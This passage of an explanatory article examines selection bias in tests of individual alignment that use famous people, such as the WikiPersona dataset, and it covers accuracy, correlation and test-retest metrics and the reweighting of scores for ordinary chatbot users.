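# Selection bias in testing individual alignment on famous, heavily documented people

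## Testing whether a model matches one particular person

Individual alignment means making the answers or predictions of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit one particular person rather than a group or an average. To test whether this has worked, researchers need people whose views they can check, so some have used politicians, athletes and other public figures, whose views are on record. The results matter mainly for what they imply about ordinary chatbot users, who are the target population, meaning the people a tester wants to learn about. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in a test differ from the target population in ways that affect the result.

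Developers train most language models on the averaged preferences of many people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This process mostly loses the disagreement among annotators. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result suits a hypothetical average user who resembles no real person very well. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, training pushes the model towards directness for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, still describe this kind of training, with one behaviour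 for all users, as the dominant approach.

Suppose a retired mechanic asks a chatbot whether to repair her old car or sell it, and all she wants is the likely price of a gearbox. A model aligned to the average person would give her a blunt verdict, because most people like blunt verdicts. A model aligned to retired people in general might give her a careful list of risks. A model would need information about her in particular to give her the answer she wants.

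Group labels miss much of what individuals think, even on ordinary survey questions. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, took pairs of respondents to American opinion surveys who shared all their recorded demographic traits and measured how often they agreed. The pairs clustered around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives the example of two Asian women, both political independents, who were asked how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep their guns unloaded. One chose "essential" and the other "important but not essential". A model given only their demographics gave the same answer for both, so it had to be wrong about at least one of them.

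### Two kinds of test

One common test has the model choose between two answers as the person would. The tester assembles preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same question with a mark on the one the person prefers. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, write down the difference between ordinary and individual alignment in these terms. Ordinary alignment looks for the model π that solves

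$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\;\pi(y_w \mid x)$$

where x is a question, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer, D the pooled pairs of many annotators, and π(y_w | x) the probability that the model gives the preferred answer. The individual version is

$$\arg\max_{\pi_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_p}\;\pi_p(y_w \mid x, p)$$

The pairs D_p now come from one person only, and the model also receives a persona p, which is a description of that person, such as a list of traits, a summary of past conversations or a set of earlier answers. Tang and colleagues use "person" for the human being and "persona" for the representation, and do not claim that the persona is faithful to the person. The distinction matters because a model can match a persona perfectly and still be wrong about the person.

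The model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. Random guessing averages 50%. The score only measures how the model ranks the two answers in each pair, so if both are poor, a model can pick the preferred one every time without ever producing something the person would like.

In the other common test, the model predicts the person's answers to held-out questions, which are questions the person has answered but whose answers the tester doesn't show the model. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for this purpose, *Twin-2K-500*, from 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money habits and many other topics. The tester gives the model a persona file containing most of a participant's answers. A separate evaluation file has the participant's answers to 88 held-out questions,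 and a retest file has their answers to the same 88 questions at a later date. A model that is given one real person's data and then answers new questions as that person would is called a digital twin.

Hwang and colleagues ran a smaller version on multiple-choice opinion questions, with a model from the GPT-3 family. The model picked the respondent's exact answer 47% of the time when given their demographics and ideology, and 54% when also given the eight earlier opinions most relevant to the question.

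Choosing between answers is closer to what a chatbot does for its user, while predicting survey answers is closer to measuring what the person believes. Success on one test is only weak evidence of success on the other, because a model could predict how someone votes and still write replies that irritate them.

### Ground truth and the appeal of public figures

Both tests score the model against ground truth, a record of what the person thinks or prefers. This record has to be about the individual. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain why group statistics are not enough. If a tester shuffles a set of predictions for many people so that each prediction is assigned to the wrong person, the average and spread of answers to every question stay the same, but the predictions no longer match the individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) likewise warns against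 treating a good match to group patterns as validation of a digital twin.

Few studies check a model's predictions against the answers of the particular people it is meant to match. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents and found only six that compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

Money is part of the explanation. Toubia and colleagues paid each participant $37 for about two and a half hours of work, or about $76,000 for the final sample, not counting dropouts. Privacy is another part. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot check how much of a later answer was already in the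 transcripts.

Public figures' speeches, votes, interviews and biographies are already public, so a tester can publish the whole dataset, and a reader who doubts a label can look it up. Nobody has to recruit or pay the people being modeled. Labeling can also take little work. For the WikiPersona dataset, Tang and colleagues chose people famous enough for a language model to make educated guesses about what they would prefer.

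### Accuracy and the two correlations

For answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

where the error is the distance between the guess and the true answer. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a guess of 6 for a true answer of 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a yes-or-no question the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some researchers, among them Park and colleagues for their main survey, count only exact matches on multiple-choice questions, which is stricter.

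An accuracy score of 0.833 is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses can also score well. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) calculated that they would score 0.629 across the outcomes in its 19 studies of digital twins. An accuracy score should therefore be reported with a baseline, a simple prediction that the model must beat before its score shows knowledge of the individual. Predicting the average answer for everyone is a tougher baseline than random guessing, which is very weak.

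Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not measure whether the numbers are at the right level. Testers compute it in two different ways, which explains many of the contradictory headlines in this field. An invented example shows the difference, with three people and three statements rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| | Libraries deserve tax money | I would ride in a driverless taxi | Airlines may charge for hand luggage |
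|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model's guess for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model here makes the same guesses for everyone, so it has no information specific to Ana, Ben or Cleo, yet its accuracy is 0.889. The correlation across one person's questions compares that person's row of answers with the guesses, and is 0.99 for Ana, 0.94 for Ben and 0.87 for Cleo. These correlations are high only because the guesses reflect that people like libraries more than luggage fees. The correlation across people uses a column instead, and measures whether the model gives higher guesses to the people who gave higher answers. The guesses in each column are identical, so this correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

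Real data show the same split. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several language models on the participants of Twin-2K-500. Correlations across one person's questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30. Ahn and colleagues directly compared a language model with averages, using a later set of studies with people from the same panel. Across one person's questions, the average answer of all the other participants had a mean correlation of 0.415 with that person's answers. The language model's mean correlation was 0.350, even though it was given the person's full survey record.

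A model's correlation across people can also rise with little or no change in its accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, so both have an accuracy of 0.833. But the second model puts the two people in the right order, and its correlation across them is perfect. Similarly, in one of their studies, giving the model full survey records instead of demographics alone raised the correlation on that question from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

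For individual alignment, correlation across people is harder to score well on by accident than accuracy, because a model has to tell people apart. But measuring it requires many people to answer the same question, and a model that is wrong about everyone by the same amount can still score well. Such a model would be little use to a single user, who needs an answer that fits them regardless of how it compares with other people's. A convincing test would report correlation together with accuracy and a baseline.

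### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

Test-retest consistency is how often, or how closely, people repeat their own answers when a researcher asks them the same questions again some weeks later. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and two weeks later chose the same option on 79.5% of them. If a person's answers to a fifth of the questions change at random, it seems unfair to fault a model for failing to predict those changes.

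Researchers usually allow for a person's own inconsistency by reporting normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency. Toubia and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.72% for their digital twins and a retest figure of 81.72% for the participants, with an average ratio of 87.67%. Random guessing scored 59.17% on the same questions, which is already about 72% of the retest figure, so the ratio does not mean that a twin is 88% as good as the original. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, predicting each person's answers from the average of the other participants reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the digital twins.

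So the division corrects for noise in the person's answers but not for how easy the questions are. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the person's earlier answer contains random variation and a steady prediction can sometimes be closer to the later answer. Ahn and colleagues use "normalized accuracy" differently, to mean plain accuracy rescaled to run from 0 to 100 with no retest, so the two kinds of figures are not comparable.

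### Where famous people come in

All these measures describe the people in the test, and famous people are unusual. They tend to be richer and older than chatbot users, and more often Western. Those in politics tend to have correlated opinions, so one opinion predicts many of the others (political scientists call this ideological constraint). The personal record, everything about a person that is available to the model when it answers, can include speeches and whole biographies for a senator, while an ordinary user may have left a few chats about recipes and tax forms. The model's training data may also include material about the senator, in which case the name alone can be enough to produce the right answer. This is a form of leakage, a good score that comes from the training data rather than from skill at learning about a new person. Each of these differences could change a score even if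 the method under test stayed the same. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. They assume that their findings transfer to people who are not famous, but concede that the questions and preferences in the dataset may be peculiar to the famous.

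## Who appears in test sets built from famous people

Tang and colleagues built the WikiPersona dataset mostly with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 named 50 famous people, wrote questions they might ask an AI assistant, and judged which answers they would prefer. The people themselves did not take part. The paper includes the instructions given to GPT-4 and lists all 50 people, so anyone can audit the dataset.

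### From topics to preference pairs

Tang and colleagues wanted people who would disagree with each other, so they started from topics on which preferences differ. They settled on 11 with GPT-4's help: sports, diet, politics, religion, age, profession, location, gender, education, family status and AI professors. GPT-4 then split each topic into at most five categories and named a famous person for each. For politics, it named Bernie Sanders as the liberal, Donald Trump as the conservative, Rand Paul as the libertarian, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the progressive and Joe Biden as the centrist. There are 54 categories but only 50 people, because Barack Obama appears in three categories and Elon Musk and Oprah Winfrey appear in two each.

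The instructions limited GPT-4 to people who were "currently living, English-speaking, and famous enough that you know about their background", which excluded most people.

GPT-4 next wrote 100 personal questions for each individual and 100 shared questions for everyone in each topic. Half of each kind went into training and half into testing, so each person has 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs. To create contrast here too, the researchers told GPT-4 to favor personal questions on which the person would want a different answer than the general public would. The shared questions had to be ones that everyone in the topic might ask while hoping for different answers. A real user's questions aren't selected this way, and for many of them the user would be happy with the answer that everyone else likes.

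Zephyr, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 50 candidate answers to each question without information about who was asking. Its first attempts were much alike, so the researchers had it list kinds of people who might be asking, pick one, and write for that kind of person. For the shared questions, these kinds were the topic's own categories, such as vegan or ketogenic. A filter then narrowed the 50 answers to four that differed in content but had similar scores for general quality. GPT-4, instructed to simulate the person's preferences, compared the four in a knockout tournament.

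In one published example, the actress Halle Berry represents followers of a ketogenic diet in the dataset, and the question is about famous global cuisines with healthier alternatives. A set of keto-friendly recipes ranked above a set of vegan ones, and the reason GPT-4 generated was that Berry follows a ketogenic diet. But GPT-4 had already selected her as the example of that diet. A model can get this pair right while knowing nothing about Berry except her diet.

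Tang and colleagues estimate that the method cost them about $500 in OpenAI fees, a tiny fraction of what Toubia and colleagues paid their participants.

### The 50 people

The median age is 57, and every person is wealthy or moderately wealthy. Tang and colleagues also recorded which traits a majority of the people in each topic shared.

| Trait | Topics (of 11) in which most people have it |
|---|---|
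| Lives in the United States | 11 |
| Wealthy | 10 |
| Heterosexual | 9 |
| Born in the United States | 8 |
| White | 8 |
| Male | 7 |

The groups for some topics are even less varied. All five people in the diet group are women who live in California and whose education ended with high school, and most are actresses. In the politics group, everyone was born in the United States, 80% are white, and 80% are male. A model that did well on the diet questions would show that it can tell five Californian celebrities apart, but this would be little evidence of how well it would answer for someone like a diabetic bus driver in Leeds.

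Much of this follows from the requirement that GPT-4 know the people well enough to judge for them, which Tang and colleagues call one of their most important criteria. It favors people whom journalists have written about extensively in English. Those people have usually had long and successful careers, so they are older and richer than most. The researchers did not intend the diet group to be all female, and they suspect it reflects articles about the fad diets of Hollywood actresses. They recommend that future studies better balance bias against how well the judge knows people.

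Picking one person per category would distort the test set even if the 50 people in it had ordinary incomes and ages. A model asked for a typical vegan names somebody famous for being vegan rather than somebody who eats mostly vegetables but sometimes has bacon, although people like that are common among chatbot users. The politics group likewise has five recognizable positions and nobody who is unsure, uninterested, or left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others.

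The categories shape the answers more for some topics than for others. If five people spread evenly across four answers, each chosen answer would have an average of 1.25 people. The average was 1.50 for professions and 2.00 for family status. Religion had the least agreement, which makes sense because being a Buddhist or an atheist affects what someone wants to read about religion, while being widowed doesn't suggest an obvious view on most things.

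GPT-4 got some facts wrong about the people in the dataset, although their fame was supposed to prevent this. Tang and colleagues note that Ellen DeGeneres, the dataset's vegan, had stopped being vegan, and that Taylor Swift was not single. The dataset also lists Prince Harry as "married without children", although he had two children by 2021, and includes Queen Elizabeth II in a set of living people, although she died in 2022, the year before OpenAI released GPT-4. Millie Bobby Brown, who was 19 in 2023, represents children up to the age of 12. Daniel Radcliffe represents people outside the United States, but the researchers' own breakdown lists everyone in the location group as living in the United States. If GPT-4 was out of date about some of the best-documented people alive, its guesses about which answers they would prefer also deserve some suspicion.

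### Checking the labels

The ground truth in WikiPersona comes from GPT-4, so the results depend on how accurate its labels are. Tang and colleagues checked the labels for five people from the politics and diet groups: Trump, Biden, Ocasio-Cortez, Berry and DeGeneres. They took ten questions for each person and asked two human annotators to choose the answer that the person would prefer. The nine annotators were friends of the researchers, aged 22 to 35 and from four countries. Each had to pass a two-question quiz about the famous person or read at least the person's Wikipedia page.

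The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of the choices. Agreement was 95% for Trump but only 70% for Biden and for DeGeneres. The check covers 50 questions out of many thousands. The margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points if all 100 human judgments were independent, but it is probably wider because two annotators judged each question.

The humans also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.49 between the two humans and 0.51 between humans and GPT-4. So GPT-4 did about as well as another outsider would, and Tang and colleagues claim only that. For Biden, kappa between the two humans was just 0.17. They may not have known what Biden would like, and many annotators reported feeling lost when comparing long answers.

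Some of the agreement may come from the instructions. Annotators were told to assume that people like answers that support their known views, and not to "overthink" the possibility that someone might want to understand the other side, as a politician preparing for a debate may. Both GPT-4 and the annotators also saw the same worked example, in which Trump prefers an answer about sunlight and bleach to one about vaccination. Of the five people, Trump had the highest agreement. That could be because his views are easy to predict, but the shared example makes it hard to tell.

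One of the quiz questions that qualified people to judge for DeGeneres had "vegan diet" as its correct answer, with a note that this was true at least at one point in her life. An annotator and GPT-4 could therefore agree that she would like a vegan recipe and both be out of date.

Outside judges can also agree because they share an impression of the person. Hedrih (2024), in *ChatGPT's assessments of public figures' personalities*, reports on a study in which ChatGPT's ratings agreed strongly with those of human raters, though somewhat less when the researchers controlled for the public figures' likeability and demographics. In WikiPersona, the answers GPT-4 chose on behalf of AI professors were noticeably longer than the ones it rejected, and the word "expert" appeared in its reasons far more often than for other groups. Tang and colleagues think these choices may reflect an assumption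 that professors like detail, which is a generalization about the profession and isn't based on information about any of the five professors.

Only the five people can confirm what they prefer, and Tang and colleagues list asking them as future work. Until then, a score of 65% on this dataset means a model's answers matched GPT-4's guesses 65% of the time. If the human annotators were right every time they disagreed with GPT-4, a model that predicted the five people's preferences perfectly would score only 78%.

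### What the models managed

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of fitting a model to a person. The simplest was prompting, putting information about the person in front of the question and leaving the model unchanged. Given two examples of a person's preferred answers, Zephyr scored 49% on the personal questions and 50% on the shared ones, no better than guessing. Three other small models did no better, even when software picked out the most relevant examples. But a later version of the paper, whose new title begins *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary*, reports that larger models were quite good at personalizing from a prompt.

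The researchers also trained a separate small add-on to the model for each person. The add-ons did much better than prompting, but mainly for the person each was trained on. On the shared questions, they were no use for anyone else. The add-ons also needed very different amounts of data to beat the untrained model. Fewer than 20 training pairs were enough for Berry's, while Trump's needed 60.

The most successful approach was one model trained on many people at once, with a description of the relevant person in front of every question. For a new person, the developer then only needs a new description. In one experiment the researchers trained the model on ten of the topics and tested it on people from the eleventh, with these average scores:

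| Information placed before the question | Personal questions | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 52% |
| An arbitrary tag | 56% | 53% |
| Examples of the person's preferred answers | 60% | 60% |
| Zephyr's description, written from examples | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4's description, written from examples | 61% | 64% |
| The person's name | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-4's description, written from the name | 63% | 67% |

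Tang and colleagues treat the last two rows as upper bounds, since a name helps only if the model already has information about the person. The description GPT-4 wrote from examples scores the same as the name and within three points of the description it wrote from the name. At first sight this is encouraging for ordinary users, who can supply examples but aren't famous.

However, in another experiment the researchers swapped the descriptions so that each person got somebody else's, and scores on the personal questions hardly changed. Most of the gain in the left-hand column must therefore come from something other than knowledge of the individual, perhaps from preferences that many of the 50 people share. The single-person add-ons support this conclusion, because they also improved scores on other people's personal questions.

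On the shared questions, the wrong description lowered performance a lot, so the model was using information about the person. But Zephyr had written its answers to these questions to suit the topic's categories. A model can do well on them by working out that someone is a progressive or eats a ketogenic diet, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this kind of personalization is simpler to learn. It is a useful skill, but it is closer to fitting a group than to individual alignment. Results on the half of the test meant to capture individual interests show little sign of individual alignment.

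The models also wrote full answers to two questions per person. The jointly trained model won 63% of its comparisons on average when given GPT-4's description of the person, compared with 47% without a description. GPT-4 again judged the answers while playing the famous person, so this result has the same weaknesses as the labels.

Averages also hide differences between people. Prompting did not raise the scores of the people who scored lowest. In the jointly trained model, better descriptions produced more even gains. The two inputs that evened out the scores most were the person's name and a string of numbers compressed from the person's examples. The second would be available to ordinary users, but it did poorly on the shared questions. Tang and colleagues saw no clear bias against any demographic group. However, the dataset has only 50 people, so some groups have just a handful of members,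 and it includes no poor people, so it cannot show whether they fare worse.

Training on other topics carried over least well to politicians. The model scored 61% on politicians' personal questions when the training data included politics, and 54% when it did not. Tang and colleagues explain that politicians are famous almost entirely for their political opinions, so even their "personal" questions are about politics. A drop this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003), but the researchers made 22 such comparisons, and the result narrowly misses significance under the strictest correction for that number. The score on the shared political questions did not drop. The experiment also tested only how well training on actors and athletes carries over to politicians, when the most important question here is whether success with politicians carries over to anyone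 else. At most, the result suggests that politicians are an unusual group to test on.

### The case for transfer

Tang and colleagues have a reason to assume that their findings extend to people who are not famous. When Zephyr or GPT-4 writes a description from examples, it is not given the person's name, so in principle the same procedure would work for the retired mechanic with the old car. Each description also uses only four examples, which a chatbot user could supply in an afternoon.

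The weakness in this argument is that GPT-4 had already used the name to write the questions and choose the preferred answers, so the examples summarize what the person is famous for. From Ocasio-Cortez's examples, GPT-4 inferred a user with progressive or liberal leanings and an interest in the Green New Deal, the climate program she is best known for promoting. From Serena Williams's, it inferred somebody in professional sports, perhaps a coach or an athlete. Leaving out a name does not help much if the questions reveal who the person is. Other researchers have tested this more directly by hiding names in different ways.

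The actor Ian McKellen is in the dataset to represent people over 65. GPT-4 picked up on his age from his examples, describing a relatively old, possibly retired person who likes botany and takes an interest in eldercare. Zephyr described "Sarah Johnson", a writer and historian who enjoys historical reenactments. Neither description mentions the theater or his campaigning for gay rights.

Tang and colleagues also measured how many words the inferred descriptions shared with those GPT-4 wrote from names. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's inferred descriptions scored 0.29 against the right person's description and 0.26 against a random other person's. For Zephyr, the scores were 0.23 and 0.22. Counting shared words is a crude test, because two accurate descriptions can use different words. Still, if the inferred descriptions captured the individual, the gap between the two scores ought to be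 wider.

An ordinary user's examples would be less revealing. Nobody would have written the mechanic's questions to be typical of her, and her first four might be about a gearbox, a birthday message, a sore knee and the opening hours of the tip. A description based on those would probably be vaguer than anything in WikiPersona. But she may also need it less, because the answer most people like would suit her on many everyday questions. Personalization would then add less for her than for the 50 people GPT-4 chose for their differences. WikiPersona's scores are therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary user would gain, even if the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

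### How other test sets choose their people

WikiPersona is unusual in how openly it documents its choices, but other researchers have also relied on fame. In the earlier *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had language models play 50 real people from an online list of influential people, along with 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's fiction. They first chose the fictional characters by the length of their Wikipedia pages, a direct measure of documentation, then swapped in more women and villains for balance. They describe no such adjustment for the real people, of whom 11 are women.

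Of the 50 real people, 39 had died by the time the paper came out, among them Christopher Columbus, Ludwig van Beethoven and Queen Victoria. Five of the 50 also appear in WikiPersona: Trump, Obama, Winfrey, J.K. Rowling and Elizabeth II. Kovač and colleagues used well-known figures because a name is a simple way to define a character precisely, provided the model's training data covered that character well enough, which it would not for an ordinary person. They gave the models each character's name and, for the real people, a few words such as dates and occupation.

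Kovač and colleagues gave each model a 40-item questionnaire about values after short chats on unrelated subjects such as chess or grammar, and measured whether the simulated people stayed in the same order from one chat to the next. For example, if the simulated Gandhi cared more about tradition than the simulated Henry Ford after a chat about chess, they checked whether he still did after a joke. The best model had an average correlation of 0.50 for the real people and 0.43 for the fictional ones. The study did not test whether the models were right about anyone, so a model could score 1 while being wrong about all 50. The result matters for individual alignment mainly because it shows that models of that generation struggled to stay in character even as some of the most famous people in history.

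*InterviewSim* (2026) is a framework for building and testing simulations of real people from their interviews. It compares a model's answers with interview answers that the model has not seen. This is better ground truth than WikiPersona's because it comes from the person's own words instead of GPT-4's guess. The researchers took their initial list of people from Wikipedia biographies in several fields, then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for more names to get beyond well-known figures.

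That extension probably widened the range of fame but still left out people who have none. Gemini can only suggest people it has some information about, and everyone in the set had to have an "established biographical footprint", the same kind of filter as in WikiPersona. They also needed an interview transcript of at least five minutes, preferably a good one in English. The set can therefore represent only people who have been interviewed, although the stated aim was a "diverse and representative population".

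| Test set | Where the names came from | Other conditions | What a model has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiPersona (Tang and colleagues) | GPT-4, one person per category | Living, English-speaking, familiar to GPT-4 | GPT-4's guess at the preferred answer |
| Real people in Kovač and colleagues | An online list of influential people | None stated | Its own answers after a different chat |
| *InterviewSim* | Wikipedia biographies and suggestions from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Established biography, interview of five minutes or more | The person's own answers in interviews |

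Interviews also introduce bias. People who give them regularly have practiced their answers, repeat their favorite stories, and know an audience is listening, which could make them easier to predict than someone who has never had to explain their opinions to a stranger. Tests based on legislators' votes also use a record the people made themselves, but they include only politicians. The mechanic could not get into any of these test sets, and the more strictly a tester insists on a good public record, the less the people in the test resemble her.

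## When a score on a selected group says something about everyone else

Statisticians have long studied assumptions like the one Tang and colleagues make about transfer, mostly for opinion polls and medical trials. Results from that work show what must be true for a test score to apply to people who weren't tested, and how far off the score will be otherwise.

### Where the error comes from

Imagine that somebody could run a test on every chatbot user. Each user would then have a score, G, for how well the method works for them. Let R be 1 for the people who are actually in the test and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the population, E(R), is the share of the population in the test. People outside the test add nothing to the average of R × G, so dividing E(RG) by E(R) gives the mean score in the test. Subtracting the population mean, E(G), gives the error in using one for the other:

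$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) \;=\; \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, G)}{E(R)}$$

Cov(R, G), the covariance of selection and score, is positive if people with high scores are more likely to be in the test, negative if they are less likely to be, and zero if the score is unrelated to who is in it. Covariance also depends on how many people are in the test, and dividing by E(R) corrects for that. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the tester found the people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used it to work out when a huge dataset is less informative than a small one.

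Suppose two famous people in a population of ten score 0.80 and the other eight score 0.60. Testing only the famous people gives a mean of 0.80, which is 0.16 above the population mean of 0.64. The share tested, E(R), is 0.2 and E(RG) is 0.16, so the covariance of R and G is 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.032. Dividing this by 0.2 gives the error of 0.16. If the tester drops one of the famous people, the covariance and the share tested both halve, to 0.016 and 0.1, so the error is still 0.16.

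The same thing happens in reverse when a tester adds more famous people. The covariance and the share grow in proportion, so the error stays the same until the tester recruits people who aren't famous. Only the margin of error shrinks, which makes the tester more confident in an estimate that is no more accurate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If famous people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, a test on 50 of them has a 95% margin of about ±0.03, and a test on 5,000 has one of about ±0.003, but both intervals are centered on the famous people's mean.

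Meng also rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here f is the share of the population in the test (equal to E(R)), σ is the standard deviation of scores across the population, and ρ is the correlation between score and being in the test. If the method worked equally well for everyone, σ would be 0 and any test group would have the same mean as the population. The middle term is large when the test covers little of the population. With 50 people out of a billion users it is about 4,500, so a correlation of 0.0002 would put the test mean nearly one standard deviation away from the population mean. The tester can't estimate this correlation from the test, because everyone in it has R = 1.

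Elections are one of the few cases in which survey answers can later be checked against the true result. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same theory to a poll from the 2024 election and reports that states with bigger samples had bigger errors in the predicted Trump vote.

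The identity covers only the error from selection and assumes that the scores are correct. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) criticizes Meng's framework for leaving out measurement error. In WikiPersona, any errors in GPT-4's labels are in addition to the error from selection.

### Reweighting and its two conditions

If a test has too many people of one type, the tester can average the scores within each type and then combine these averages using the target population's shares:

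$$\text{estimate} = \sum_{z} \left(\text{mean score of type } z \text{ in the test}\right) \times \left(\text{share of type } z \text{ among users}\right)$$

Demographers have used this method, known as standardization, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate it with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. They take the effect for each age group from the trial and weight it by that group's share of New York's population.

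Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did something similar for chatbots. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversation, and adjusted the results to match census figures. They could make this adjustment because they had recruited people from 22 demographic groups, each supplying at least 1,848 comparisons. Their ranking still depends on the assumption that, for example, a 60-year-old who does paid studies online likes the same answers as other 60-year-olds with similar backgrounds.

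A reweighted score is right if two conditions hold:

1. Every type of user appears in the test.
2. Within each type, being famous does not change the score.

The first is necessary because a tester can't give extra weight to people who aren't there. The second is harder to check. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) relies on a version of it to correct ratings of AI systems when the raters are unrepresentative. The paper calls a violation "concept drift", and avoiding it requires recording enough about the raters and the content to account for the ratings in both populations. The method combines reweighting with a model that predicts the ratings. It works if either part is good enough, but only when there is no concept drift, so better statistics would not fix a test on famous people if fame itself changes the score.

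Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to show their assumptions in a diagram of what influences what, with a marker wherever the two populations might differ. A researcher who leaves the outcome unmarked is in effect claiming that the second condition holds. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", but Tang and colleagues stated their assumptions publicly.

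Leaving the marker off is hard to justify for famous people. A senator and a retired mechanic may have equally consistent political opinions, but the senator's longer record and any leakage would tend to raise her score.

If a tester makes the size of the record part of the type, so that the model's score for heavily documented people is never used to estimate its score for anyone else, the first condition fails, because a test on famous people has nobody in the type "has left a few chats about recipes". The tester can satisfy only one of the two conditions unless fame and the size of the record make no difference to the score. Shortening the senator's file to four sentences would help with the size of the record, but wouldn't remove her from the training data.

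Types can also fail because they stand in for something else. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers have no data on age and use language skills instead. People with the same skills may be much older in one city than in the other, and so respond differently to the treatment.

Suppose a tester wants to adjust for how well people's opinions fit together, but only knows who strongly supports a party. The method being tested scores 0.85 on people whose opinions fit together and 0.65 on everyone else. If 95% of the strong supporters in the test have opinions that fit together, their mean score is 0.84. If only half of the strong supporters among users do, their mean score is 0.75. Reweighting by party support would use 0.84 for both groups of strong supporters.

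### A worked example

People are coherent, in the sense used here, if their political opinions fit together, as politicians' tend to. Suppose again that a method scores 0.85 on coherent people and 0.65 on others. The test consists of public figures, 80% of whom are coherent, while only 20% of users are. These numbers are invented.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the test | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 | 0.81 |
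| Score after reweighting | 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.65 | 0.69 |
| True score, if ordinary people of each type score 0.08 lower | 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.57 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the case where the model does worse on ordinary people because it doesn't know them. The test score is then 0.20 too high, and reweighting removes only 0.12 of that. If the task is to choose between two answers, where guessing scores 0.50, the method beats guessing by 0.31 on the test but by only 0.11 for actual users.

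Because the test includes no unknown people, the tester would get 0.69 after reweighting whether the penalty for being unknown was zero, 0.08 or 0.15. The tester can partly address this by reporting how large the penalty would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Here, a penalty of 0.19 would bring the score down to the level of guessing. A reader who thinks 0.19 is implausibly large can still conclude that the method does better than guessing for ordinary users, but not by how much.

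Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. In a test of 50 people with these shares, the ten who are not coherent have to represent 80% of users, so each counts 16 times as much as a coherent person. By the usual formula for unequal weights, which also appears in Meng's analysis, the 50 people then give about as much precision as 15 equally weighted ones. Two odd cases among the ten could change the result a lot.

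A small random sample of users would do better. If the standard deviation is 0.10, testing 100 users would give a margin of error of about ±0.02, which is easily small enough to tell 0.61 from 0.81. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 per person for their survey, and at that rate 100 people would cost $3,700. Some of the people invited would refuse, which would also introduce selection bias, but refusing a survey probably affects the score less than being a senator does.

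### Scores, rankings and effects

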